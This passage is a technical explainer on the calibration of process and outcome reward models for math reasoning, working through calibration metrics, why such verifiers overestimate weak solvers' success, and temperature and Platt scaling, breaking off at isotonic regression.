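# Recalibrating reward models and verifiers that predict success on reasoning problems

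## What do these models predict, and how is their calibration measured?

A reward model, or verifier, is a machine-learning model that scores solutions to problems. Here, a language model called the solver writes the solutions, and a program can check the answers, such as the final number in a mathematics exercise. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several solutions, or to decide which unfinished attempt to give more computing time. The scores usually lie between 0 and 1. If they are read as probabilities of success, about eight in ten of the solutions that score 0.8 should be correct.

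Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Reward models are often poorly calibrated. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) found that even strong open models give scores that are too high, especially for weak solvers and hard problems. Recalibration corrects a trained model's probabilities using an additional set of labelled examples, called the calibration set. Most of the direct evidence on recalibrating reward models dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from mathematics, with open models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

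### One problem, followed step by step

A rectangle has an area of 65, and its length is 3 more than twice its width. How wide is it? A solver might write:

1. Let the width be w. The length is then 2w + 3.
2. The area gives w(2w + 3) = 65, so 2w² + 3w − 65 = 0.
3. The discriminant is 9 + 520 = 529, and its square root is 23.
4. The positive solution is w = (−3 + 23)/4 = 5.

The answer, 5, is correct. If we cut the solution off after step 1 and let the same solver finish it eight times, the results will differ because language models choose each next word partly at random. Each sampled continuation from a partial solution to a final answer is called a rollout. Five of the eight rollouts might end at 5 (the counts in this example are invented), which gives an empirical success rate after step 1 of 5/8, or 0.625. After step 2 the equation is in place and less can go wrong, so perhaps seven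 of eight rollouts succeed, a rate of 0.875.

On another attempt, the solver expands the bracket wrongly at step 2 and writes 2w² + 3 = 65. Most of the eight continuations from there reach w = √31, but one goes back, expands the bracket correctly and gets w = 5. The success rate is therefore 0.125, even though the step is false.

Behind these counts stands the quantity that matters for everything that follows. The success probability of a partial solution is the chance that a given solver, continuing from it, reaches a correct final answer. Park and colleagues write it as

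$$p = \Pr(\text{the solver eventually reaches a correct answer} \mid q, x_{1:t}),$$

where $q$ is the problem and $x_{1:t}$ are the first $t$ steps. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, put the solver into the symbol itself, which is a useful reminder. Hand the correct step 2 to a much stronger solver and the success probability may be 0.99; hand it to a very small one and it may be 0.4. Neither figure is the true one for "that step". The probability belongs to the pair of partial solution and solver, and strictly speaking to the solver's sampling settings as well. Park and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random each word choice is), and another temperature could have given other rates. A typical reward model receives the problem and the steps but nothing about the solver,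 which is one reason for its optimism.

Rollouts also supply much of the training data. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) calls the model that produces the continuations the "completer", and it need not be the solver that wrote the first steps. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives formulas for two common ways of turning the completer's rollouts into a label. A soft label is the share of rollouts that end correctly. A hard label is 1 if at least one of them does, and 0 otherwise. For the false expansion above, the soft label is 0.125 and the hard label is 1.

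A process reward model (PRM) scores a solution after each step. What the score estimates depends on how developers trained the model, and researchers use the term PRM loosely. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve it for a model that judges whether the current step is correct, and call a model that predicts later success a value model. They argue that labels from rollouts mix the two. The two targets can differ widely, as in the rectangle example. Step 1 is correct, so a perfect judge of steps would score it 1, but a perfect forecaster for this solver would score it near 0.6. The false expansion would score 0 from the judge and about 0.1 from the forecaster.

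Most of the evidence concerns the Qwen team's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the main PRM in both Park and colleagues' work and *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026). To build its training data, Zhang and colleagues kept only examples where the rollouts and a language model judge placed the first error at the same step. This filtering makes the data better for finding mistakes, but it does not make the resulting score a forecast of what a particular 1-billion-parameter solver will do next. Park and colleagues present success probability as one possible interpretation of a PRM's score, then measure how badly that interpretation fits.

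### Finished solutions are already right or wrong

An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a finished solution. Once the solver has written w = 5, the answer either matches the reference or doesn't, so the success probability is 1 or 0. If the answer is correct and the ORM gives it 0.7, the missing 0.3 is due only to the ORM's limitations, and a better ORM would score the same text higher. The success of a partial solution still depends on steps the solver has yet to sample, so even a perfect predictor has to output a probability such as 0.625.

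Calibration still makes sense for an ORM. Of all the finished solutions it scores 0.7, seven in ten should be correct. But each solution's label is either 0 or 1, and no number of rollouts can refine it. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes an example outside mathematics, a reward model that scores a software-engineering agent's whole record of actions, which is labeled good or bad. Park and colleagues note that most earlier work on the confidence of language models also had this form, and they distinguish their own problem from it.

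Learned verifiers of this kind go back to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions for each training problem in a set of grade-school exercises, labelled every solution by its final answer alone, and trained a model to output the probability that a solution is correct. Flawed reasoning that happened to reach the right number therefore counted as correct. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, then set ORMs and PRMs side by side, though in a sense that differs from today's. Both of their models scored every step. The ORM learned from whether the final answer was right, the PRM from human judgements of whether the steps so far were correct. By the definitions above, their ORM was the forecaster of success and their PRM the judge of steps. (The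 verifier of Cobbe and colleagues, too, made a prediction after every word fragment by default, so it was already forecasting from partial solutions.)

### Ranking is a different skill

A reward model can pick good solutions even if its scores are poor estimates of the probability of success. Squaring scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, for example, gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Any strictly increasing transformation does the same, so, as Park and colleagues point out, choosing the top-scoring solution does not require calibration. Process reward models (PRMs) are usually evaluated on this kind of selection, but the results give almost no information about whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of success.

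Transforming scores without changing their ranking is only guaranteed to leave the chosen answer unchanged when solutions are compared by their individual scores. Uesato and colleagues preferred a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer. If two solutions with scores of 0.4 give the answer 12 and one with a score of 0.7 gives 15, then 12 wins by 0.8 to 0.7. Squaring the scores keeps the solutions in the same order, but 15 now wins by 0.49 to 0.32. A transformation of step scores can likewise change how whole responses rank when the step scores are multiplied together, as Zhang and colleagues do. It can also greatly change decisions that use the score's actual value, as in adaptive sampling, which uses each problem's estimated success probability to choose how many solutions to sample.

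### Four measures on six predictions

*SWE-RM* describes calibration in terms of the bias at each score α, which is the share of cases with that score that succeed, minus α. A calibrated model has zero bias at every score. In practice, few cases share exactly the same score, so researchers use summary measures, four of which recur in this literature. The table gives six invented predictions to compute them on, each with a label from eight rollouts.

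| Partial solution | Score | Correct rollouts of 8 | Success rate | Score minus rate | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 7 | 0.875 | +0.085 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.94 | 4 | 0.500 | +0.440 | 0.194 |
| C | 0.92 | 2 | 0.250 | +0.670 | 0.449 |
| D | 0.65 | 7 | 0.875 | −0.225 | 0.051 |
| E | 0.65 | 3 | 0.375 | +0.275 | 0.076 |
| F | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | +0.125 | 0.016 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probability and label. The last column adds up to 0.792, and dividing by six gives a score of 0.132. Lower is better, as with the other three measures. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so partial solution C alone accounts for more than half of the total.

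The positive Brier score counts only overestimates. It sets every negative difference to zero before squaring, so D drops out and the result is 0.123. Nearly all the error in this table therefore comes from overestimates. A model that always outputs 0 gets a perfect positive Brier score, so the measure is useful only alongside the ordinary Brier score.

Expected calibration error (ECE) first sorts the predictions into bins by score. With ten bins of equal width, the choice of Qiao and colleagues, A, B and C fall into the top bin, where the mean score is 0.94 and the mean success rate 0.542. The gap is 0.398. D and E share a bin with a mean score of 0.65 and a mean rate of 0.625, a gap of 0.025. F sits alone with a gap of 0.125. ECE weights each gap by the share of predictions in its bin:

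$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{3}{6}(0.398) + \tfrac{2}{6}(0.025) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.125) = 0.228.$$

Average calibration error averages the same gaps but gives every non-empty bin equal weight, which yields (0.398 + 0.025 + 0.125)/3 = 0.183. The single prediction F therefore carries as much weight as A, B and C together. This is useful for assessing rarely used parts of the scale, but it makes the measure noisy when some bins hold only a few cases.

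In the middle bin, the score for D is far too low and the score for E is far too high, but these errors nearly cancel, so the bin looks almost perfectly calibrated on both binned measures. The Brier score avoids this problem and is also a proper scoring rule. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, its expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one, so overstating or understating confidence cannot improve it on average.

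### The forecaster that always gives the same number

The six success rates in the table have a mean of 0.5. If a forecaster outputs 0.5 for every partial solution, regardless of its content, all six predictions land in one bin, where the mean score and the mean success rate are both 0.5. Its ECE and average calibration error are therefore both exactly zero.

| Measure | Reward model | Constant 0.5 |
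|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.132 | 0.083 |
| Positive Brier score | 0.123 | 0.036 |
| ECE | 0.228 | 0 |
| Average calibration error | 0.183 | 0 |

The constant scores best on all four measures, but it cannot tell the partial solutions apart. The reward model overestimates success, yet it correctly orders 10 of the 13 pairs that differ in both score and success rate. Park and colleagues mention this defect of binned measures. ECE may fall after recalibration because the scores have become accurate probabilities or because they have all moved close to the average, and ECE cannot distinguish between the two.

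Each result therefore needs a constant forecaster as a baseline, compared on the Brier score because a constant at the mean success rate has zero ECE by construction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a decomposition of the Brier score that, in its usual form, is: Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variance of the labels. Resolution measures how far success rates differ between cases with different scores. A constant at the mean has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score equals the variance of the labels. A model must score below that to show that it carries usable information about individual cases. The guide recommends the calibration term as an alternative to ECE that needs no bins. This seems slightly overstated, because when scores seldom repeat, one still has to group or smooth them to estimate the success rate at each score.

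Park and colleagues recalibrated a PRM on problems from MATH, a collection of competition exercises, and tested it on, among other things, 60 much harder problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). For the smallest solver, Llama-3.2-1B, ECE on AIME fell from 0.2364 to 0.0041. But this solver answers only 0.42% of those problems correctly at a single attempt. If its partial solutions succeed about as often as its whole attempts, a forecaster that always outputs zero has an ECE of about 0.0042. Recalibration did correct the PRM's overestimates of success, but a model could reach a similar ECE without being able to tell one partial solution from another. The average calibration error for this solver on AIME is still 0.1306 after recalibration. That would fit a model that correctly puts nearly all its scores in the lowest bin and has a few higher scores that are badly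 calibrated.

When a paper doesn't report the Brier score of a constant forecaster, we can still calculate a rough upper bound. A forecaster that always predicts the mean success rate $m$ has a Brier score equal to the variance of the success rates, which is at most $m(1-m)$ because the rates lie between 0 and 1. The larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, solves 2.68% of the AIME problems at one attempt, so the constant forecaster's score would be at most about 0.026, which is probably better than the recalibrated PRM's 0.0414.

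This comparison has two limitations. The 2.68% comes from whole attempts, while the Brier score covers partial solutions, which gives long attempts more weight. The constant forecast also uses the AIME average, which nobody knows in advance. Predicting 0.47, the same solver's success rate on MATH500 (a 500-problem test set from MATH), for every AIME problem would give a Brier score of about 0.2, and the recalibrated PRM does far better than that. Comparing the PRM with the MATH500 constant tests whether the correction carries over to new problems, while comparing it with the AIME constant tests whether its scores contain any information beyond the average.

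### Noise in the labels

The success rate from eight rollouts is an estimate, and a coarse one. If the true success probability is $p$ and the rollouts are independent, the number of correct ones among $N$ follows a binomial distribution, which is also how Qiao and colleagues model it. The rate then scatters around $p$ with variance $p(1-p)/N$, and the expected squared error of a score $r$ comes to

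$$(r - p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}.$$

For a perfect predictor, the first term is zero and the second remains, so the expected Brier score is the mean of $p(1-p)/N$ over the test set. With $N = 8$, this floor is 0.031 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.011 at $p = 0.9$ or $p = 0.1$. Lowering it requires more rollouts for each partial solution, which take a lot of compute; adding more partial solutions to the test set does not lower it. Park and colleagues sampled eight solutions for each problem and eight rollouts from every step of each solution, so a problem with ten-step solutions needs 640 rollouts.

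Averaging $y(1-y)/(N-1)$ over the observed rates $y$ gives an estimate of the floor, which is 0.024 for the six predictions above. About 0.024 of the reward model's 0.132 is therefore noise that no recalibration could remove. About 0.060 of the constant's 0.083 is true variation between partial solutions, which a better predictor could in principle capture.

ECE is less affected, because averaging within each bin cancels most of the scatter before the comparison. Some scatter remains in bins with few partial solutions. With 20 partial solutions near $p = 0.5$ and eight rollouts each, a perfect predictor will still show a gap of about 0.03 by chance. All of this assumes the rollouts are graded correctly. Qiao and colleagues used another language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to judge whether each final answer matched the reference, and the formula doesn't account for any mistakes it made.

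The same formula explains why a Brier score means little unless the reader knows what kind of labels it was computed against. A 0/1 label is the case $N = 1$. At $p = 0.5$, the same perfect predictor has an expected Brier score of 0.25 against 0/1 labels, 0.031 against success rates from eight rollouts, and 0.016 against rates from sixteen. A score of 0.20 could be very good against 0/1 labels but would be very poor against success rates.

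Even papers that share a definition of success probability measure it differently. Park and colleagues used eight rollouts per label. Qiao and colleagues used sixteen, on problems with images, and took 1,000 partial solutions from each benchmark. Ma and colleagues used the same six solvers as Park and colleagues, but averaged the Brier score over problem-response pairs and computed ECE with twelve bins. They also scored their own method by the mean of its predicted distribution and the rival method by its median, which favours their method when the distribution is skewed because the mean minimises expected squared error. Comparisons within one table are safer than comparisons between papers, but they also need checking. In Park and colleagues' results on MATH500, ECE and average calibration error before recalibration agree to four decimal places for all six solvers, which should rarely happen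 because the two measures use different weights.

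## Why do reward models overestimate success?

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B overestimates success for all six solvers that Park and colleagues tested. Two solvers are general-purpose Llama models, two are Qwen math models, and two (marked R1) are small models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model R1. Park and colleagues compared the reward model's uncorrected scores with success rates from eight rollouts per partial solution. ECE ranges from 0.098 to 0.279 on MATH500 and from 0.236 to 0.508 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems.

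| Solver | MATH500: solved at one attempt | ECE | Share of overestimates | AIME: solved at one attempt | ECE | Share of overestimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.279 | 92% | 0.4% | 0.236 | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.237 | 87% | 2.7% | 0.284 | 98% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.155 | 85% | 9.3% | 0.401 | 98% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.098 | 84% | 8.9% | 0.355 | 97% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.131 | 71% | 7.8% | 0.476 | 97% |
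| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.110 | 71% | 14.1% | 0.508 | 97% |

The share of overestimates is the positive Brier score divided by the ordinary one. It would be about 50% if overestimates and underestimates were balanced. Histograms of score minus success rate also show overestimation, with little mass below zero and often a separate peak near +1. A partial solution in that peak has a score close to 1, although almost none of its eight rollouts succeeded. Park and colleagues found similar overestimation in two other process reward models, though one of them, ReasonEval-7B, was already fairly well calibrated.

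On MATH500, weaker solvers generally have larger errors. On AIME the order almost reverses: the smallest Llama has the lowest ECE and R1-Qwen-7B, the best of the six, has the highest. When nearly all the error is overestimation, ECE is close to the mean score minus the mean success rate, so we can work backwards to the mean score. It comes to about 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME and somewhere between 0.5 and 0.65 for R1-Qwen-7B. The PRM does mark down the small model's work, presumably because many of its steps contain visible mistakes. R1-Qwen-7B writes steps that look right and still fails about six times in seven. In relative terms the small Llama remains the worst case, with a mean score more than fifty times its success rate. (There are only 60 AIME problems, so differences between neighbouring solvers may be chance.)

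### Before the first step

The PRM's scores are most clearly wrong before the solver has written anything. The PRM then receives only the problem, so it gives the same score whichever solver will answer. Park and colleagues used this score to decide how many solutions to sample, aiming for a 99% chance that at least one would be correct. A single sample meets that target only if the score is at least 0.99.

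With uncorrected scores, the rule produced the same averages for every solver: 1.04 samples per problem on MATH500 and 1.25 on AIME. Every problem receives at least one sample, so at most a quarter of the 60 AIME problems received more than one. The remaining problems, at least 45, scored 0.99 or higher even for Llama-3.2-1B, which succeeds in fewer than one in 200 attempts at AIME problems.

Scoring an empty solution 0.99 is sensible as a judgement of the steps written so far, because it contains no mistakes, but the score is useless as a forecast of success. This difference between judging and forecasting explains much of the overestimation. However, a PRM that does forecast success can also be wrong because it learned from a different solver.

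### Two parts of one error

Qiao and colleagues split a PRM's error into two parts. Let $r$ be the score of a partial solution, $q_{\text{label}}$ the success probability of the solver whose rollouts supplied the training labels, and $q_{\text{now}}$ that of the solver now in use. Then

$$r - q_{\text{now}} = (r - q_{\text{label}}) + (q_{\text{label}} - q_{\text{now}}).$$

The first bracket is called PRM uncertainty and the second is called policy uncertainty, where "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the solver. Plainer names are model error and solver gap. The equation always holds because it adds and subtracts the same quantity, so experiments can only measure how large the two parts are.

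Suppose that after step 1 of the rectangle problem, the solver used to make the labels would succeed with probability 0.95 and the current solver with probability 0.60. If the PRM's score is 0.90, the model error is 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05 and the solver gap is 0.95 − 0.60 = +0.35. The PRM underestimates the first solver's chance of success by 0.05 and overestimates the current solver's by 0.30. If the current solver were stronger than the one used to make the labels, the solver gap would be negative and would contribute to underestimation.

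To demonstrate both parts, Qiao and colleagues built a PRM on InternVL3-8B, a model that reads images as well as text. Their training set, VisualPRM400K-v1.1, labels each partial solution with its success rate over sixteen rollouts by InternVL2.5 models. They held back all of one group of problems, Geometry3K, and a fifth of every other group from training. They then plotted the distribution of errors in four settings.

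| Test problems | Group used in training? | Source of the success rates | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathV360K | Yes | The solvers behind the labels | Centred on zero, with some spread |
| Geometry3K | No | The solvers behind the labels | Substantially larger |
| UniGeo | Yes | InternVL2.5-2B, a weak solver | Too high on average |
| MathVision | No | InternVL2.5-2B, a weak solver | Too high by more |

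The solver gap is zero in the MathV360K and Geometry3K settings, so all the overestimation observed there is model error. This error is larger on unfamiliar problems, as expected.

The UniGeo result is the best evidence for a solver gap. UniGeo problems were in the training data, and the PRM showed no overall bias on MathV360K, which was also in the training data, so the weaker solver probably caused the bias. However, the plot shows the total error, and attributing it to a solver gap assumes that the PRM is as unbiased on UniGeo as on MathV360K. The UniGeo partial solutions already had success rates from the solvers used to make the labels. Subtracting the weaker solver's rate from this rate for each partial solution would have measured the gap directly. MathVision is harder to interpret because the problems, the source of the partial solutions and the solver all changed at once. Its larger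 bias could come from the solver gap or from the PRM's own error.

Park and colleagues' results offer another check. Zhang and colleagues produced the rollouts for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, and the 7B version is also one of the six solvers. For that solver the gap should be fairly small, though not zero, since the 72B model supplied labels too. Its ECE is indeed the lowest of the six on MATH500, at 0.098. On AIME it is 0.355. A mismatch between solvers can hardly account for most of that, so the model error must be large on hard problems. (Park and colleagues' appendix leaves "Math" out of this solver's name. If the appendix is right, the match is looser.)

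### What the labels teach

A PRM can overestimate even the solver that produced its labels, because of the way developers turn rollouts into labels. Take a partial solution with success probability $p$ and $N$ independent rollouts. All of them fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. If a step counts as good whenever at least one rollout succeeds, the chance of a positive label is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

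A model trained on such hard labels with the usual cross-entropy loss learns to predict this chance, not $p$. For $p = 0.2$ and $N = 8$, the chance is 0.83.

| Success probability | Learned from hard labels, N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

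With eight rollouts, the overestimate peaks at 0.65, when $p$ is about 0.26. Partial solutions that usually fail but sometimes succeed are therefore overestimated most, and these are common when a weak solver works on moderately hard problems. Extra rollouts increase the overestimate, because each one is another chance for a lucky success. Soft labels, which record the share of successes, don't have this bias, and extra rollouts make them more precise.

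Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, introduced both kinds of label for PRMs and saw a related effect. They hand-labelled 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school exercises, and compared the automatic labels with their own. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels matched theirs on 86% of steps at $N = 4$, but agreement fell as $N$ rose beyond that, and they suspected false positives were the cause. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as $N$ rose. The comparison supports the explanation but doesn't measure calibration, because it only concerns whether steps are correct.

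They nevertheless trained their PRM on hard labels, which came from eight rollouts by a completer, LLemma-7B. Hard labels fitted a standard language-model training pipeline, with one special token for "has potential" and another for "no potential", and soft labels did not substantially improve the verifier's performance. They measured performance by the accuracy of the solutions the verifier selected. That accuracy depends on how the verifier ranks solutions, so the test could easily miss a large difference in calibration.

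In the same paper, Wang and colleagues found that a completer produced noticeably worse labels when it had not seen the test questions during training, and they concluded that completers should learn the questions in advance. This may well help to locate errors. But a completer that has practised on a problem probably solves it more often than a new one of equal difficulty, and the labels then reflect the higher rate. I expect a PRM trained on these labels to overestimate success on new problems, even with the same solver, though nobody has tested this directly.

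Solving the formula for $p$ fails to undo hard labelling when the PRM cannot distinguish good partial solutions from hopeless ones. For example, a group of partial solutions might look the same to the PRM, although half have success probability 0 and half have 0.5. With eight rollouts each, about 50% receive a positive label, so the PRM outputs 0.50. Solving for $p$ then gives 0.08, while the true average is 0.25. Fitting the correction to observed success rates avoids this problem.

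### Qwen2.5-Math-PRM judges steps

Zhang and colleagues also started from hard labels with eight rollouts. When they raised the share of successful rollouts that a step needed to count as correct, results worsened steadily both for selecting answers and for finding errors. Hard labels also clearly beat soft ones after they filtered the data for agreement with a language-model judge. They argue that a correct step deserves a label of 1, and that a soft label of 0.6 only blurs the line between correct and incorrect steps. This argument is sound for a model that judges steps, but a model that forecasts success needs the information in the 0.6.

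The filter also means that $1-(1-p)^8$ no longer describes what the released model learned. If a step is correct but the problem is so hard that all eight rollouts fail, the hard label is 0, the judge finds no error there, and the filter discards the whole solution. Such examples could have taught the model that correct work on a very hard problem often ends in failure. In a trial on 860,000 samples, the filter kept only about 40%. Zhang and colleagues also removed every step after the first one labelled incorrect. The model therefore never learned how to score an otherwise valid calculation that relies on an earlier mistake, although Park and colleagues' test includes such partial solutions.

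The released model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, does behave as if it judges individual steps. Zhang and colleagues tested it on solutions that contain a wrong step but end with the right answer, taken from ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating the first error. On the 259 such solutions to olympiad-level problems, it located the error in 56.0% of cases, against 14.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Math-Shepherd model. A model that predicts success should mark these steps down less, because the solutions still reach the right answer.

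As in the rectangle example, a judge's score can be above or below the success probability. On AIME, solvers fail after plausible steps far more often than they recover from a mistake. On MATH500, underestimates account for about 29% of the squared error for the two R1 solvers but only 8% for the smallest Llama. The R1 share may be higher partly because long reasoning solutions often include mistakes that the solver later finds and fixes, and partly because of noise in the success rates.

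### Which correction fits which cause

Inflation caused by hard labels can be corrected by applying the same function of the score to every problem. In the simplest case, the inflated score rises whenever the success probability rises, so a single increasing curve fitted to success rates can correct it.

Correcting for the solver gap requires a separate fit for each solver. A partial solution gets the same score whichever model continues it, so one curve shared by Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-7B must be wrong for at least one of them wherever their success probabilities differ. Each solver needs its own rollouts, which take a lot of compute. Even a separate curve for each solver may not be enough, because it can correct only for the average gap at each score. A weak solver may nearly match a strong one on a routine exercise and fall far behind on a competition problem, even when both partial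 solutions score 0.9.

Scores that rate steps instead of predicting success need a correction that depends on the problem. Before the first step, at least 96% of MATH500 problems and at least 75% of AIME problems score 0.99 or higher. Llama-3.1-8B solves 47% of the MATH500 problems and 2.7% of the AIME problems in one attempt. No function of the score alone can give both rates, even if it is fitted only to this solver, unless tiny differences above 0.99 happen to separate the two sets. Park and colleagues argue more generally that rescaling the scores works only when the errors are consistently in the same direction, and that a better correction has to use the content of the problem and the position of the step.

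Model error on unfamiliar problems also varies with the problem, but it is harder to correct because the calibration set may contain no similar problems. Qiao and colleagues respond by using an ensemble to lean towards lower scores. This helps against overestimation but risks marking down solutions that would have succeeded.

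## What can temperature scaling and isotonic regression correct?

Score-only recalibration corrects each score without using any other information about the partial solution. Developers fit a curve to the scores and success rates in a calibration set, then use that curve to correct new scores. The rollouts for the calibration set take a lot of compute, but the correction takes almost none. The methods differ mainly in the curves they allow. Temperature scaling has one adjustable parameter, Platt scaling has two, and isotonic regression allows any curve that never decreases.

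The following calibration set is invented. It contains eight partial solutions by a weak solver, each with eight rollouts.

| Score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts of 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Success rate | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Every score is too high. The mean score is 0.66, while the mean success rate is 0.33. The Brier score is 0.156, while a constant forecast of 0.33 would have a Brier score of 0.054.

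### Temperature scaling

A PRM typically ends in two raw outputs, called logits, one for "good" and one for "bad". The softmax function turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

$$r = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{good}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{good}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{bad}}}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \ell_{\text{good}} - \ell_{\text{bad}}.$$

Only the difference $d$ matters. It equals the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$, so anyone who has the score can work back to it. Temperature scaling divides $d$ by a positive number $T$ and then computes the score as before:

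$$r_T = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}.$$

A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, so $d = \ln 19 = 2.94$. Dividing by $T = 2$ gives 1.47, which makes the corrected score 0.81. This $T$ changes only the PRM's score, after the solver has written its steps. The solver's sampling temperature follows the same formula but controls how the solver samples tokens.

| Original score | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
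| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

To fit $T$, developers try different values and keep the one with the smallest error on the calibration set. Park and colleagues give the Brier score as an example of the error to minimise. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) uses the negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. With only one number to fit, a fairly small calibration set is enough. (It is safer to save the logits than the scores, because a score that the software has rounded to exactly 1 has an infinite $d$, and no $T$ can lower it.)

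On the eight partial solutions above, temperature scaling lowers the Brier score from 0.156 to a minimum of 0.078, reached at about $T = 7.4$. This is still worse than the constant forecast's 0.054.

### No temperature moves a score across 0.5

Temperature scaling divides $d$ by a positive number $T$, which never changes the sign of $d$. Since $d$ is positive exactly when the score is above 0.5, a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5 at every temperature. If a partial solution scores 0.9 and its true success probability is 0.1, raising $T$ moves the score towards 0.5 but never past it. The squared error can fall from 0.64 to just over 0.16, but only with a $T$ so high that every other score also ends up close to 0.5.

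Raising $T$ increases scores below 0.5, which is the wrong direction for the PRM because its predictions are already too high. In the example, the partial solution with a score of 0.10 failed in all eight rollouts, yet at $T = 7.4$ its corrected score is 0.43. Raising $T$ is the right correction when high scores are too high and low scores are too low.

Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling in 2017 for neural network classifiers. The method cannot move a score across 0.5, which is useful there because, as *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* notes, it never changes the predicted class and so leaves accuracy unchanged. A PRM's two classes are eventual success and failure. A weak solver often fails after steps that score 0.9, so a good correction has to change the predicted class from success to failure.

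On MATH500, at least 96% of the problems score 0.99 or higher before the first step. Temperature scaling keeps all of these scores above 0.5, so the average forecast is at least 0.48 for any $T$. Llama-3.2-1B solves 23% of the problems at one attempt, so temperature scaling must overestimate its success by at least 0.25 on average. This limit is not a problem for Qwen-2.5-7B, which solves 80%, because a score of 0.99 becomes 0.80 at $T = 3.3$.

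### Platt scaling adds an intercept

Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, has a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$:

$$r_{\text{Platt}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a d + b)}}.$$

Temperature scaling is the special case $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. With an intercept $b$, the corrected score is 0.5 at $d = -b/a$, which can be anywhere. For example, setting $a = 1$ and $b = -4.39$ turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1.

On the eight partial solutions, the Brier score is lowest at about $a = 0.46$ and $b = -1.38$, where it is 0.019, compared with 0.078 for the best temperature. These values change an original score of 0.95 to 0.5, 0.90 to 0.41, and 0.10 to 0.08.

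Platt scaling can also undo much of the inflation that comes from training on hard labels. With eight rollouts per label, a PRM trained this way learns scores of 0.34, 0.57, 0.83 and 0.94 for success probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Platt scaling with $a = 0.54$ and $b = -2.35$ changes these scores to 0.06, 0.10, 0.18 and 0.30. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it never moves a score across 0.5, and three of the four scores are above 0.5 when they should be below it. The Platt fit is worse at higher success probabilities, where 0.50 comes out as 0.66.

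*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) defines the method on the classifier's raw score, while *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applies it to the logit, as in the formula above. The logit version seems better suited to PRMs, whose scores cluster near 1. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, but their logits differ by 2.3, so a curve fitted to logits can still separate them.

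*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* also measured the effect of Platt scaling, but on probabilities that language models reported themselves, not on reward-model scores. For four models without extra training, the Brier score fell by 0.077 to 0.102. For three trained models, which had much less calibration error to remove, it fell by 0.001 to 0.007. Platt scaling barely changed the ranking of cases, moving the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one) by at most 0.003. The ranking could change because each subject area had its own scaling curve, so cases from different areas could swap places.

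Park and colleagues and Qiao and colleagues both compared temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning against a quantile head. Neither group included Platt scaling, the simplest method that avoids the 0.5 limit. A poor result for temperature scaling in these comparisons may be due to its missing intercept, so it does not show that Platt scaling's two parameters would be too few.

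### Isotonic regression and histogram binning

Isotonic regression looks for the function $g$ with the smallest squared error on the calibration set,

$$\sum_i \big(g(r_i) - y_i\big)^2,$$

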